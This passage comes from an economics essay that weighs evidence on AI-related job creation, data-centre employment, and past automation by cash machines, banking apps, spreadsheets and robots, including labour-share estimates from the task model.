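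AI may have created those 20 jobs. Or it may have done nothing for engineers and discouraged firms from hiring anyone else, or firms may have wanted more engineers for reasons unrelated to AI. The calculation gives the same answer in every case, so it can't establish what caused the growth or whether AI raised total employment. The Economist accepts part of this, saying that grid upgrades and other factory building account for some of the 320,000 jobs and that AI won't have created all of the 730,000.

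The gain can become a loss when measured against a different trend. US employment in computer and mathematical occupations, a group of about five million people, grew by 9.8% between 2022 and 2025, compared with 20.5% between 2016 and 2019. If these occupations had grown at the earlier rate, they would have roughly half a million more jobs. That doesn't prove AI caused the shortfall either, because technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

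Figures for small occupations are even less reliable. In January 2026 the same newspaper reported that the United States had 21% more paralegals than three years earlier, but annual figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show a 2.6% fall between 2022 and 2025. The difference may be due to the newspaper's use of six-month averages of monthly survey data. Figures that vary this much with the averaging method are weak evidence for either a rise or a fall. The same caution applies to the 11% rise in paralegals between 2023 and 2025 that the September article gives as a sign that AI has made legal work cheaper and increased demand for it.

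Job categories also change. The January article showed growth of around 30% among project management specialists, a category statisticians added only in 2018. Business and financial occupations, the much larger group that includes them, grew by less than 10%, so some of the new project managers had probably been doing similar work under another title. The professions close to AI could have gained people in the same way, for example when an employer starts calling its statisticians data scientists.

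### Counting AI jobs by title

Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up* points out that official statistics can miss jobs that new technologies create. Several organisations have therefore counted job advertisements or online career histories instead.

LinkedIn estimates that AI created about 640,000 US jobs between 2023 and 2025. According to press coverage quoted by Human Progress, this figure comes from job postings and includes heads of AI and AI engineers, but not temporary construction workers. LinkedIn separately estimates that the US gained nearly half a million data-centre jobs over the same period. In *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, Shapero, gives worldwide totals of 1.3 million new AI roles and more than 600,000 data-centre jobs.

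The Economist reports a preliminary estimate by Gad Levanon, an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, that about 1% of professional jobs, or around one million, would not exist without AI. The estimate covers jobs at AI companies and AI-specific roles elsewhere. If one million is 1%, there would be 100 million professional jobs, far more than the term usually covers, so the figures must be very approximate. Levanon's data come mostly from LinkedIn career histories, so this estimate isn't fully independent of LinkedIn's own.

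Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a narrower definition, counting only people with specialised skills who contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* puts their number at about 519,000 in March 2026. Some of them were probably doing this work before ChatGPT, which would make the number of new jobs smaller.

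ITIF estimated that in 2024 firms added about 8,900 people to develop, train and operate AI models, while data centre construction provided more than 110,000 jobs, about 12 times as many. For the construction figure, ITIF assumed that each large data centre needs roughly 1,500 workers on site, which implies that about 73 were being built at once.

| Estimate for the United States | What it counts | Number |
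|---|---|---|
| The Economist, since 2022–23 | Jobs above trend in selected industries and professions | About 1,000,000 |
| Levanon, 2026 | Jobs that would not exist without AI | About 1,000,000 |
| LinkedIn, 2023–25 | New AI-specific jobs | About 640,000 |
| LinkedIn, 2023–25 | New data-centre jobs | Nearly 500,000 |
| CSET, March 2026 | Everyone in technical AI development | About 519,000 |
| ITIF, 2024 | New jobs developing and running models | 8,900 |
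| ITIF, 2024 | Data-centre construction jobs | Over 110,000 |

These numbers overlap, so they can't be added together. The two estimates of a million agree largely by coincidence, since Levanon's leaves out the electricians and factory workers who make up almost a third of The Economist's. LinkedIn's 640,000 AI jobs average 320,000 a year, about 36 times ITIF's figure for 2024. Much of that gap probably comes from LinkedIn's broader definition, which includes people who adopt AI at other companies as well as those who develop it.

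A new title doesn't always mean an additional job. The pay-data company Pave found 6,200 employees who had "AI" added to an existing job title, according to the Miami Herald, and product managers with such titles earned a base salary about 26% higher than those without. Some may have rare skills, while others may be doing the same work as before under a better-paid title. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said AI had created 13 new job categories there in two years, as reported in PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI* (2026), but those categories could include few jobs or many.

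ITIF compares its total with the 12,700 job losses attributed to AI in 2024 and concludes that the gains far exceed the losses. But more than 90% of the gains were in construction, and the builders will need other work when the data centres are finished.

### Building a data centre and running it

Microsoft has finished the first building of a very large AI data centre at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, so its staff there can now be counted rather than forecast. Microsoft (2026) says that nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed over two years and that nearly 550 full-time employees now support the building. The number of builders on site peaked at more than 3,000, according to The Daily Reporter (2025). Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* gives the initial investment as $3.3 billion, or about $6 million for each permanent job. Microsoft expects a second building to bring the total to around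 800 employees after 2028, which would add fewer than half as many jobs as the first.

Elsewhere, the available numbers are mostly forecasts. Meta expects its $10 billion data centre in El Paso, Texas, to employ more than 4,000 people at the peak of construction and more than 300 afterwards, according to Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?* Meta first planned to spend $10 billion on its Hyperion site in Louisiana and employ at least 500 people there, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*. In its *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, the planned investment has grown fivefold but the planned number of permanent jobs has only doubled, to about 1,000. Meta expects to reach that number by 2036, according to the radio station KPEL.

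The job promises for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, vary the most. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a guaranteed minimum of 57 jobs and a forecast of about 100 from the first phase. An article in the Texas Observer gave a figure of 357. Oracle (2025), which supplies the computing, promised nearly 1,700, but that figure includes a nearby expansion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the eight original buildings cost $31.2 billion and were all running by November 2026.

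| Site | Investment | Builders | Permanent staff | Investment per permanent job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Pleasant, first building | $3.3 billion | Over 3,000 at peak | Nearly 550 | $6 million |
| El Paso | $10 billion | Over 4,000 at peak | Over 300 | $33 million |
| Hyperion, first plan | $10 billion | 5,000 at peak | 500 | $20 million |
| Hyperion, current plan | Over $50 billion | 7,500 at peak | 1,000 | $50 million |
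| Abilene | $31.2 billion | Over 6,400 a day | 357 to 1,700 | $18 million to $87 million |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the investment figures may differ in what they include, especially chips. But permanent staff clearly don't increase in proportion to spending. At Hyperion, the planned floor area grew from 4 million to nearly 10 million square feet, so the number of jobs has followed floor area more closely than the cost of what goes into the buildings.

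Data centres also need people to supply them and generate their electricity. Microsoft's *Local benefits of AI infrastructure in Wisconsin* forecasts that the state's data centres will support 5,970 lasting jobs, only 1,850 of them in-house. ITIF mentions estimates of 3.5 additional local jobs for each one inside a data centre. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, the economist Michael Hicks objects that models of this kind count gross effects, because they assume that every opening adds a job to the region, even if the person who fills it leaves another local employer.

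Bahar and Wright, in *New evidence on data center employment effects*, tried to measure the net effect by comparing places that got a large data centre with places where a company had announced one and then cancelled it. This comparison matters because counties with data centres were already growing faster than others. Over the first ten years, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications, which meant roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Bahar and Wright had only 52 cancelled projects for comparison, and they have already revised their earlier results.

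Other studies find larger effects. Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* reports that Yue and Zeng found a county's employment rises by about 3.5% when a data centre opens. In a county with 50,000 jobs that would be 1,750, roughly ten times Bahar and Wright's estimate. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) uses the location of old transport corridors and fibre-optic access points to separate the effect of data centres from the reasons companies chose a county. It finds lasting gains in total employment, and the effect on construction is stronger in the short run. A county can gain jobs at another county's expense, so none of these results can be scaled up to the whole country.

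### What happens when construction levels off

As with looms and robots, the number of construction jobs depends on how much new equipment firms install each year. Suppose technology companies start 25 large data centres every year. Each employs 1,500 builders for three years, in line with ITIF's assumptions, and then 150 permanent staff. From the third year onwards, 75 sites are under construction at a time and employ 112,500 builders, close to ITIF's figure for 2024.

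If companies keep starting 25 data centres a year, the number of builders stays at 112,500. The permanent staff grows by 3,750 a year and would take 30 years to match the number of builders. If companies stop after ten years, all the building jobs disappear within three years, leaving 37,500 people to run 250 data centres. Some building work would return whenever the sites needed new cooling equipment or chips.

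The jobs are attractive while they last. Indeed Hiring Lab finds that US job advertisements mentioning data centres more than doubled in the two years to June 2026, while advertisements for all jobs fell by roughly 12%. About a quarter of those mentioning data centres were for installation and maintenance workers, whose advertised hourly pay was 42% higher than for similar work elsewhere. The count includes any advertisement containing the words "data center", so some of the jobs have little to do with one. Even so, such advertisements made up only six in every 1,000.

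Higher pay also draws workers away from other projects. Hansen (2026), in *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms*, reports that Georgia's data centres compete with other developments for skilled workers. Gene Lantrip, a home builder in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that houses now take two months longer to finish. When an electrician leaves a housing project for a data centre, any count of AI jobs rises by one, but total employment rises only if the home builder hires a replacement who was out of work. The same shortage makes it easier for construction workers to find other work later.

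### The people who work around the software

Much of the other new work involves making models usable. Data annotators label training data and judge models' answers. Forward-deployed engineers adapt a model to a customer's files, rules and existing programs. Other people check the model's output and deal with the cases it can't handle.

Forward-deployed engineers matter for premise 3 because their work resembles installing a machine. Each new customer may need weeks of an engineer's time. If that remains true, jobs will grow with the number of customers. But if engineers can reuse most of what they build for one bank at the next, the work per customer will fall.

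The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky found a similar arrangement before language models became common. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he describes 19 months inside a start-up that ran an online market for local services such as plumbing and tutoring. Workers across the Philippines completed or improved on the tasks the software performed, and workers around Las Vegas talked to customers by telephone to keep their trust as the product changed. The software created both kinds of work, but much of it was done thousands of miles from the plumbers and tutors who used the site.

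One start-up can't show how common such jobs were or how long they lasted. Nationally, customer-service employment has fallen 10% since January 2023, which suggests that the telephone work has become less secure. Annotation has survived so far, and LinkedIn includes it among the new AI roles. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) puts annotators' median pay at $51,000 a year, far below what software developers earn. The share of companies with an AI product manager fell from a 2023 peak of 1.1% to 0.8% in early 2024, then rose to 2.4% by early 2026, according to the Pave data in the Miami Herald.

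Checking AI's work and handling exceptions can take up much of the labour it saves. For example, an office might carry out 100 reviews a week. Eighty are routine and take half an hour each, and 20 are difficult and take three hours each, for 100 hours in total. If software takes over all the routine reviews, it automates 80% of the cases but only 40% of the work. Checking each of its reviews for 15 minutes uses up 20 of the 40 hours saved. If correcting mistakes and updating the system take another 20, the office needs as many people as before.

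Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, works out this kind of threshold for the reviews a company conducts before it buys or builds software, such as those of security, contracts and cost. Canale also tested three AI models on 300 invented projects, each requiring several reviews. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 95% of individual reviews correctly but got every review right for only 77% of projects. The weakest scored 74% and 25%. A company that needs every review to be right would still have to find the faulty ones, and may have to check them all to do so.

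An ordinary rule-based program completed all 1,700 reviews correctly because Canale had supplied the rules and put the facts in a form it could read. In a real company, somebody has to write those rules and obtain any missing contract or test result, so people may still do much of the preparation after the review is automated.

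## Employment after robots compared with employment after office software

AI has been creating and removing jobs for only a few years, but economists have decades of employment data on robots, cash machines and office software. If software automation creates fewer jobs than mechanical automation, those data should show some sign of it. Banking offers the most direct comparison, because cash machines and then banking apps took over work from the same workers.

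### Bank tellers and cash machines

Chemical Bank installed the first American cash machine on Long Island in 1969. According to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), the number of cash machines in the country rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Many people would have expected the number of tellers to fall, and the economist Timothy Taylor admits to the same guess in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). In 2011 President Obama used cash machines as an example of how businesses had learned to manage with fewer workers.

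Bessen, who also studied the cotton mills, has the best-known explanation. Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox* quotes him as saying that an average urban branch needed about 21 tellers before cash machines and about 13 afterwards. Employment depends on both the size and the number of branches:

tellers = branches × tellers per branch

With 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, banks would need 62% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. In *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, Bessen argues that because each branch cost less to run, banks opened enough new ones to make up for the lost jobs. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time sorting out customers' financial problems.

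But banks had another reason to open branches. From the 1980s, many states relaxed their rules on where banks could operate. Taylor adds this to Bessen's account, and Bessen mentions it himself. Suppose a state has 1,000 branches with 20 tellers each, and deregulation leads banks to open another 600. With cash machines, each branch needs 13 tellers, and the total rises from 20,000 to 20,800. Without the machines, the same 1,600 branches would employ 32,000. In this example, cash machines eliminate 11,200 jobs even though the number of tellers rises.

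Bessen is right if cash machines themselves caused most of the new branches. The teller totals are consistent with the evidence whether or not they did, so only an estimate of how many branches banks would have opened without the machines could settle the question. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, wrote that banks were managing growing assets with fewer workers, and thought cash machines might have contributed to the job losses, along with bank failures and mergers. Those losses include bank employees of all kinds, but teller numbers may also have fallen for a time between 1985 and 2002, which comparing only those two years would not show.

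Repair work had little to do with the survival of bank tellers' jobs. Econlife reports that 110,850 people repaired computers, cash machines and office machines in 2013, when the country had roughly 400,000 cash machines. Even if all these repairers had worked only on cash machines, there would have been about one for every four machines, and most presumably repaired computers and office equipment.

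### Bank tellers and banking apps

Teller numbers kept rising until about 2007 and have since fallen by more than two-fifths.

| Year | Tellers in the United States | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | |
| 2007 | 607,960 | +2.9% |
| 2011 | 544,150 | −2.7% |
| 2020 | 423,570 | −2.7% |
| 2025 | 339,200 | −4.3% |

The first three counts come from the 2002, May 2007 and May 2011 editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages*. The 2020 count comes from the bureau's survey. The 2025 figure is the starting point for the bureau's projections, so it may not be exactly comparable with the others.

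In a separate household survey, published as FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), the number of full-time tellers also peaked in 2007, at 342,000. It was 163,000 in 2023 and 183,000 in 2025. The recent rise may be sampling error, since figures for small occupations fluctuate, but it is a reason to be cautious about the faster decline in the last row of the table.

The decline in teller numbers began around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, but the crisis was probably not the main cause. If it had been, the decline should have slowed once the economy recovered, yet teller numbers fell as fast between 2011 and 2020 as between 2007 and 2011. In the household survey, the number of full-time tellers in 2010 was only 3% below its 2007 peak, and most of the fall came later.

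Deregulation can't explain the decline either, because states did not restore the old limits on branches. It could help explain why growth stopped, since banks would eventually have all the branches they wanted in newly opened territory. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) attributes the expansion before the crisis largely to deregulation, and the closures since 2010 to technology. The number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan).

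Narayanan and colleagues base their argument on which branches closed. In recent years banks have closed about 5% of branches a year in the areas where customers are quickest to move their money for a better interest rate, and less than 2% where customers are slowest. The customers who move their money quickly tend to be educated people who are comfortable with digital banking and seldom visit a branch. They are also less profitable, so banks might have closed those branches even without apps. Narayanan and colleagues answer that apps are part of the reason these customers are less profitable, because apps make it easy to move money.

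Other economists blame the low interest rates that followed the crisis, which reduced what banks could earn on deposits. Low rates probably mattered for a time, but Narayanan and colleagues estimate that deposits were worth less to banks in 2022–24 than in 2016–19, even though interest rates had risen much further.

*Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of mobile phones. 3G networks made mobile banking practical. Telephone companies built them later in counties with frequent lightning, which raises maintenance costs, so the researchers could compare counties that got 3G earlier or later for reasons unrelated to banking. Full coverage reduced the number of bank branches in a county by 1.4%, and more than twice as many branches closed in counties with younger populations as in those with older populations.

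The effect is small compared with a national fall of about 22%. But 3G was an early step, and people took years to change how they banked. The study also counts branches, not tellers, and a bank can cut tellers without closing branches.

Since 2011, banks have both closed branches and employed fewer tellers at each remaining one. The totals imply about six tellers per branch around 2011 and a little under five now. Each change accounts for roughly half of the fall in teller numbers. Bessen gives a much higher figure of 13 tellers per urban branch, so his figures probably describe unusually large branches or include other staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects branch staffs to keep shrinking, partly because video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches.

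Teller employment rose alongside cash machines while banks were opening branches, but the machines helped to reduce it once banks stopped opening them. Banking apps differ from early cash machines mainly because they let customers do without the branch, where tellers still had work. This difference arises partly because apps are software, but it does not depend on how many people maintain the technology.

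Apps created work for programmers. Going by Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, about 189,000 software developers work in finance and insurance, while 269,000 teller jobs have disappeared since 2007. Nobody has counted the programming jobs that replaced tellers, but the number must be much smaller than 189,000, because many of those developers were already there in 2007 and many work for insurers or on trading systems.

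### Bookkeepers, accountants and spreadsheets

The spreadsheet is a purer case of software automation than anything in banking. It took over the arithmetic that bookkeepers did by hand, and the usual account is that employment rose anyway. The columnist Greg Ip, quoted in The Dangerous Economist's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026), writes that the number of accountants and financial analysts grew by more than the number of bookkeepers fell. David George's figures for bookkeepers and financial analysts show the same pattern.

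Official figures support the direction of the change but not George's occupational labels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* counts 1,532,400 of these clerks in 2025, so George's loss of a million implies there were once about 2.5 million. Household survey figures in FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) show the number working full time falling from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 1,004,000 in 2004, two decades after offices began to use spreadsheets. But the bureau counts fewer than half a million financial analysts, so George's gain of 1.5 million must include other occupations. The more of these are included, the less likely it is that the spreadsheet explains the growth.

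Accountants are a better example. Evans observes in *Predicting AI job exposure* that their number kept rising through a century in which calculating machines, mainframes and spreadsheets automated more and more of their work. If an accountant can test ten versions of a budget in an afternoon, managers may start to ask for ten. These jobs belong to people who use spreadsheets to do more than was practical on paper, rather than to people who build or service the software.

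The rise has been interrupted. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology’s Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites an analysis that found 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years before, a fall of about 18%. Employers complain of a shortage, so job losses to software don't fully explain the fall, but software may have helped cause the shortage by making the profession less attractive. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter expect business software to replace people at simple accounting tasks and help them with complex ones. They note that the median pay of accounting graduates fell further behind that of finance graduates, with the gap growing from about $5,000 to $17,000 in roughly a decade, while students moved from accounting to finance.

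Other office jobs have done worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counts only 40,400 word processors and typists, and expects a third of those jobs to disappear by 2035. It also expects fewer jobs in keeping employers' computers running. There were 323,600 network and computer systems administrators in 2025, and the bureau projects a 4% decline.

Bessen tested whether tellers and accountants were typical by comparing employment growth in American occupations that used computers a lot with growth in those that used them less. An average level of computer use was associated with an extra 1.7% of employment growth a year in the occupation itself. But an occupation tended to shrink when others in the same industry used computers, as typesetters did when graphic designers took over their work. With both effects combined, computer use was associated with a gain of 0.45% a year, or about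 14% over 30 years.

Bessen cautions that this may not be cause and effect, since employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were growing for other reasons. Computer use is also a loose measure of automation, because a travel agent and a programmer might both work at a computer all day but have very different job prospects. Still, the result is good evidence that office computers had not caused large net job losses by 2016, when he wrote. He also found that employment tended to fall in low-wage occupations and rise in high-wage ones.

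### Robots in American, German and Spanish industry

Economists have measured the effect of robots more carefully than that of spreadsheets, partly because robots are easier to count. The most influential study, by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), covers local labour markets in the United States. Robots spread much faster in some industries than in others, so a town with a car factory was more exposed to them than a town with a furniture factory. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in each industry, then compared changes in employment and wages between more and less exposed areas.

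*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) summarises the finding that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about 60% of people have jobs, a thousand workers belong to a population of about 1,670, and 0.2% of that is 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

Hunt and Hunt assumed in 1983 that each robot would replace two workers, before counting any new jobs. The later estimate can be higher because it includes indirect local effects, such as a cafe losing customers when the factory across the road cuts jobs.

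*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison of local labour markets in Germany but reached a different result. It found that robots reduced manufacturing employment, but that new jobs in services made up for the whole loss. Workers already in the factories often kept their jobs by taking on new tasks in the same plant. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who had fewer factory jobs to apply for. By contrast, when AT&T mechanised its telephone exchanges, the existing operators suffered, while the next young women found other work.

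The German result also casts some doubt on premise 2, the claim that jobs building and servicing machines were a main reason employment recovered. Germany has large robot makers, yet the jobs that offset the losses were in services. Some firms that install and program robots may be classified as service firms, but they are unlikely to account for all of the new service jobs.

The most positive results tend to come from studies of individual firms. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Within four years of adopting robots, firms produced 20 to 25% more than they otherwise would have, and employment rose by about 10%, while firms that didn't adopt robots lost jobs.

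### Why firm, regional and national results differ

These findings can all be correct at once. In an invented example, two factories in one town make the same product. Factory A buys robots, lowers its price and takes customers from factory B. People across the country spend what they save on other things, and a second town makes the robots.

| | Jobs before | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|
| Factory A, with robots | 100 | 110 |
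| Factory B, without robots | 100 | 70 |
| Other jobs in the same town | 800 | 804 |
| All jobs in the second town | 1,000 | 1,016 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,000 |

An economist who studies factory A will report that robots raised employment by 10%. One who compares A with factory B will report an even larger gain, because B lost 30% of its jobs, even though A's robots caused that loss. The industry as a whole has lost 20 jobs.

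A regional study that counts jobs in both factories and the shops around them finds that the first town lost 16 jobs. If it compares the first town with the second, it finds a gap of 32 jobs and attributes all of it to robots, even though half of the gap comes from jobs gained in the second town. National employment hasn't changed.

Whether the country gains or loses jobs overall depends on the numbers assumed in the table. If customers spent their savings on imported goods, or the robots came from Japan, the country would lose jobs. Regional studies can't settle this on their own because they compare places, so they don't measure effects that raise employment everywhere at once. Economists can adjust for trade between regions, but only by adding assumptions about how that trade works.

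Jobs making the technology are especially easy to miss. Firm-level studies leave out the robot maker, and regional studies include it only if it is in the same region as the robots. The problem is worse with software, because the people who write an accounting program may work far from every office that uses it.

### Comparing software with machines

*Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) reviews 127 studies of technology and employment in developed countries since the 1980s. Of the 15 studies that tested whether robots replaced workers, 13 found that they did. Of the 37 that tested this for information and communication technology (ICT), which covers computers and software, 23 found that it did. Most of the studies that looked for new jobs found them, and Hötte and colleagues conclude that the jobs created have typically more than offset the jobs replaced.

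Hötte and colleagues suggest that robots and ICT created different kinds of jobs. ICT mostly created work for highly skilled people, in services and in non-routine tasks. The robot studies did not cover people working alongside robots, so Hötte and colleagues infer that the jobs robots created were most likely in making and maintaining them.

They reached this conclusion by elimination, not by counting robot makers and repairers. The German service jobs and Hunt and Hunt's ratio of about one new job for every three lost are both evidence against it. If it were right, it would strongly support the maintenance-jobs argument and a real difference between machines and software.

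Counting studies gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one. Most of the robot studies also use the same figures from the International Federation of Robotics, so agreement among 13 of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Hötte and colleagues also used a lenient standard, counting a study as evidence of job creation if employment rose for at least one group of workers. Among the studies that estimated a net effect on employment, 29% found a gain and 18% found a loss. In the rest, the effect depended on circumstances or was too small or uncertain to classify as either.

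Michael Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019) measures each occupation's exposure to robots, software and AI by comparing the wording of patents with descriptions of the occupation's tasks. For example, if many robot patents describe moving or welding objects, occupations whose task descriptions use similar words count as highly exposed to robots. Employment and pay later fell both in occupations highly exposed to robots and in those highly exposed to software. Webb found that AI patents, unlike robot and software patents, mostly matched the tasks of highly skilled workers.

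This is evidence that software displaces people as machines do, but it does not show whether software creates fewer jobs, because a patent shows what work a technology can take over, not what work will appear afterwards. The measure of AI is also uncertain, since Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's scores and another widely used index of jobs' exposure to AI.

The US Census Bureau's 2019 business survey asked more than 300,000 firms about AI, robotics, other dedicated equipment, specialised software and cloud computing. In *Automation and the Workforce* (2022), Acemoglu, Anderson, Beede and colleagues found that firms using these technologies often wanted to automate tasks, and paid a smaller share of their income to workers than other firms did. But the firms reported little clear effect on how many people they employed. The answers cover only each firm's own staff,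 so they leave out jobs at software suppliers and at competitors that lost business.

Some software is used only by the firm that paid for it. *The Adoption of Non-Rival Inputs and Firm Scope* points out that all the firm's sites can use such a program at once. A chain with 500 shops therefore gains more from a good stock-control program than a chain with five. James Bessen and Cesare Righi's *Shocking Technology* (2019) found that sales and employment both grew after firms made large investments in their own software. As with the Spanish robots, some of that growth may have come at competitors' expense, and firms that expect to grow are more likely to invest.

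Aum and Shin (2024), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, make the most direct comparison. Using data on Korean firms, they separated equipment from software and estimated how easily each replaces labour. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is roughly the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. They estimated it at 0.6 for equipment and 1.6 for software. A 2022 draft gave similar estimates of 0.5 and 1.7.

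Whether the elasticity is above or below one determines whether a firm spends more or less on a technology, relative to wages, when that technology becomes cheaper. If equipment becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is 0.6, a firm uses about 6.5% more equipment per worker, but its spending on equipment falls by about 4% relative to its wage bill. If software becomes 10% cheaper, the firm uses about 18% more of it per worker, and its spending on software rises by about 6.5% relative to wages. Cheaper equipment therefore tends to raise workers' share of what the firm pays out, while cheaper software tends to lower it.

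Aum and Shin attribute two-thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share between 1990 and 2018 to software. About half of this came from firms replacing workers with software. The other half came from higher markups, the gap between prices and costs, as firms that used a lot of software became more productive and gained market share. Falling equipment prices had little effect overall.

This difference between software and machines is bad for workers, but it isn't a difference in job creation. For example, a firm that pays ten workers $600,000 of its $1 million income might grow until it pays 16 workers $1 million of its $2 million income. The labour share would have fallen from 60% to 50%, but the firm would employ six more people. Korea may also be unusual, because it uses a great many robots and its large exporters can grow without depending on customers at home.

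None of these studies isolates the effect of software being cheap to copy and maintain. Schaal gives the ease of copying as a reason to doubt that results for robots will apply to AI. But software and robots also took over different tasks, from different people, in different industries, and any of these differences could explain why employment changed differently afterwards. To separate these explanations, a study would have to compare places where machines automated a task with places where software automated the same task, and count jobs at suppliers as well as users. Banks come closest to allowing this comparison, but cash machines arrived as states were letting banks expand, and apps arrived after most of that expansion was over.

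## Whether new occupations have appeared more slowly since computers spread

Premise 4 is a forecast that no other source of jobs will make up for the building and servicing jobs that software fails to create. But offices have used computers for decades, so if software in general creates little new work, new kinds of work should have appeared more slowly during that time. Some economists have looked for signs of this in the share of each industry's income that goes to workers, and others have compared old and new lists of job titles.

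### The task model

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo model production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes spinning, weaving, dyeing, design, accounting and sales. Either people or capital can do each task, and capital includes machines and software.

The model puts the tasks in order, with those where people have the greatest advantage over capital at the top. The product needs every task between *N* − 1 and *N*. Capital can do the tasks up to a point *I*, and firms use it for all of them because it is cheaper. People do the rest. In the simplest version, where every task takes a fixed share of spending,

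labour share = *N* − *I*

Automation raises *I*, which lowers the labour share. New tasks raise *N*, which raises the labour share, because the range of tasks has a fixed length and each new task at the top replaces an already automated one at the bottom.

Suppose a product needs 100 tasks and software takes over six of them. Later, the firm adds six new tasks that only people can do and drops the six oldest.

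| | Tasks needed | Done by capital | Done by people | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 to 100 | 1 to 40 | 41 to 100 | 60% |
| After automation | 1 to 100 | 1 to 46 | 47 to 100 | 54% |
| After new tasks | 7 to 106 | 7 to 46 | 47 to 106 | 60% |

A lower labour share doesn't have to mean less money for workers. The wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour, is value added (roughly, sales minus bought-in materials and services) multiplied by the labour share. A firm with value added of $1 million and a labour share of 60% has a wage bill of $600,000. If automation lowers the labour share to 54%, value added must rise by about 11% to keep the wage bill the same. With a 5% rise, the wage bill falls to $567,000, and with a 20% rise, it grows to $648,000.

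Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that brilliant inventions threaten workers less than "so-so technologies", which replace people but save little money. Their example is automated customer service, which most people consider poor but which displaced many human representatives. In their model, the productivity effect grows with the amount a firm saves, so a program that does a job well for almost nothing should raise demand for labour in the remaining tasks more than an expensive machine would. This partly counts against the claim that cheap software is especially dangerous for workers.

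Automation in one industry can also move spending to others. Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farmers bought reapers and harvesters, the labour share in farming, meaning the part of its income that went to workers, fell from 33% to 17%. But in industry, which was growing as farming shrank, the labour share rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo see the rise as a sign of new tasks. They mention new factory jobs in cotton mills and farm-equipment works, and later office jobs. Some of the new work was therefore building the farm machines, though they don't say how much.

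### How economists infer new tasks from labour shares

Nobody keeps a record of *N* and *I*. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate how they changed from the accounts of American industries, using the formula

change in task content = percentage change in labour share − substitution effect

The substitution effect is the change in the labour share caused by wages rising faster or slower than the cost of capital. They attribute the remaining change to tasks moving between people and capital. They count a negative remainder in an industry over a five-year period as displacement, and a positive one as reinstatement.

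For example, suppose an economy has two equally large industries, and rising wages alone would have raised the labour share by 1% in each. In the first industry, the labour share falls by 5%, so estimated displacement is 6%. In the second, it rises by 4%, so estimated reinstatement is 3%. For the economy as a whole, estimated displacement is 3% and reinstatement is 1.5%, a net loss of 1.5%.

This method records only the net effect of automation and new tasks in each industry. The first industry might have lost 10% of its labour demand to automation and regained 4% through new tasks, but the method would record only a 6% loss. Its estimates of displacement and reinstatement are therefore both minimums.

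The results, as average effects per year, are as follows. The wage bill is per head of population, so population growth doesn't affect it.

| Average per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net effect of both | About zero | −0.35% |
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Growth of the wage bill | +2.5% | +1.33% |

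In the first period, automation removed a lot of work, but new tasks added almost exactly as much. In the second, automation displaced work faster and new tasks replaced it more slowly. Over the 30 years, the net effect was to reduce demand for labour by about 10%. If new tasks had kept adding work at the earlier pace, the total loss would have been about 7%. Manufacturing did much worse, with automation displacing about 1.1% of labour demand a year, or about 30% over the period, before counting any new tasks.

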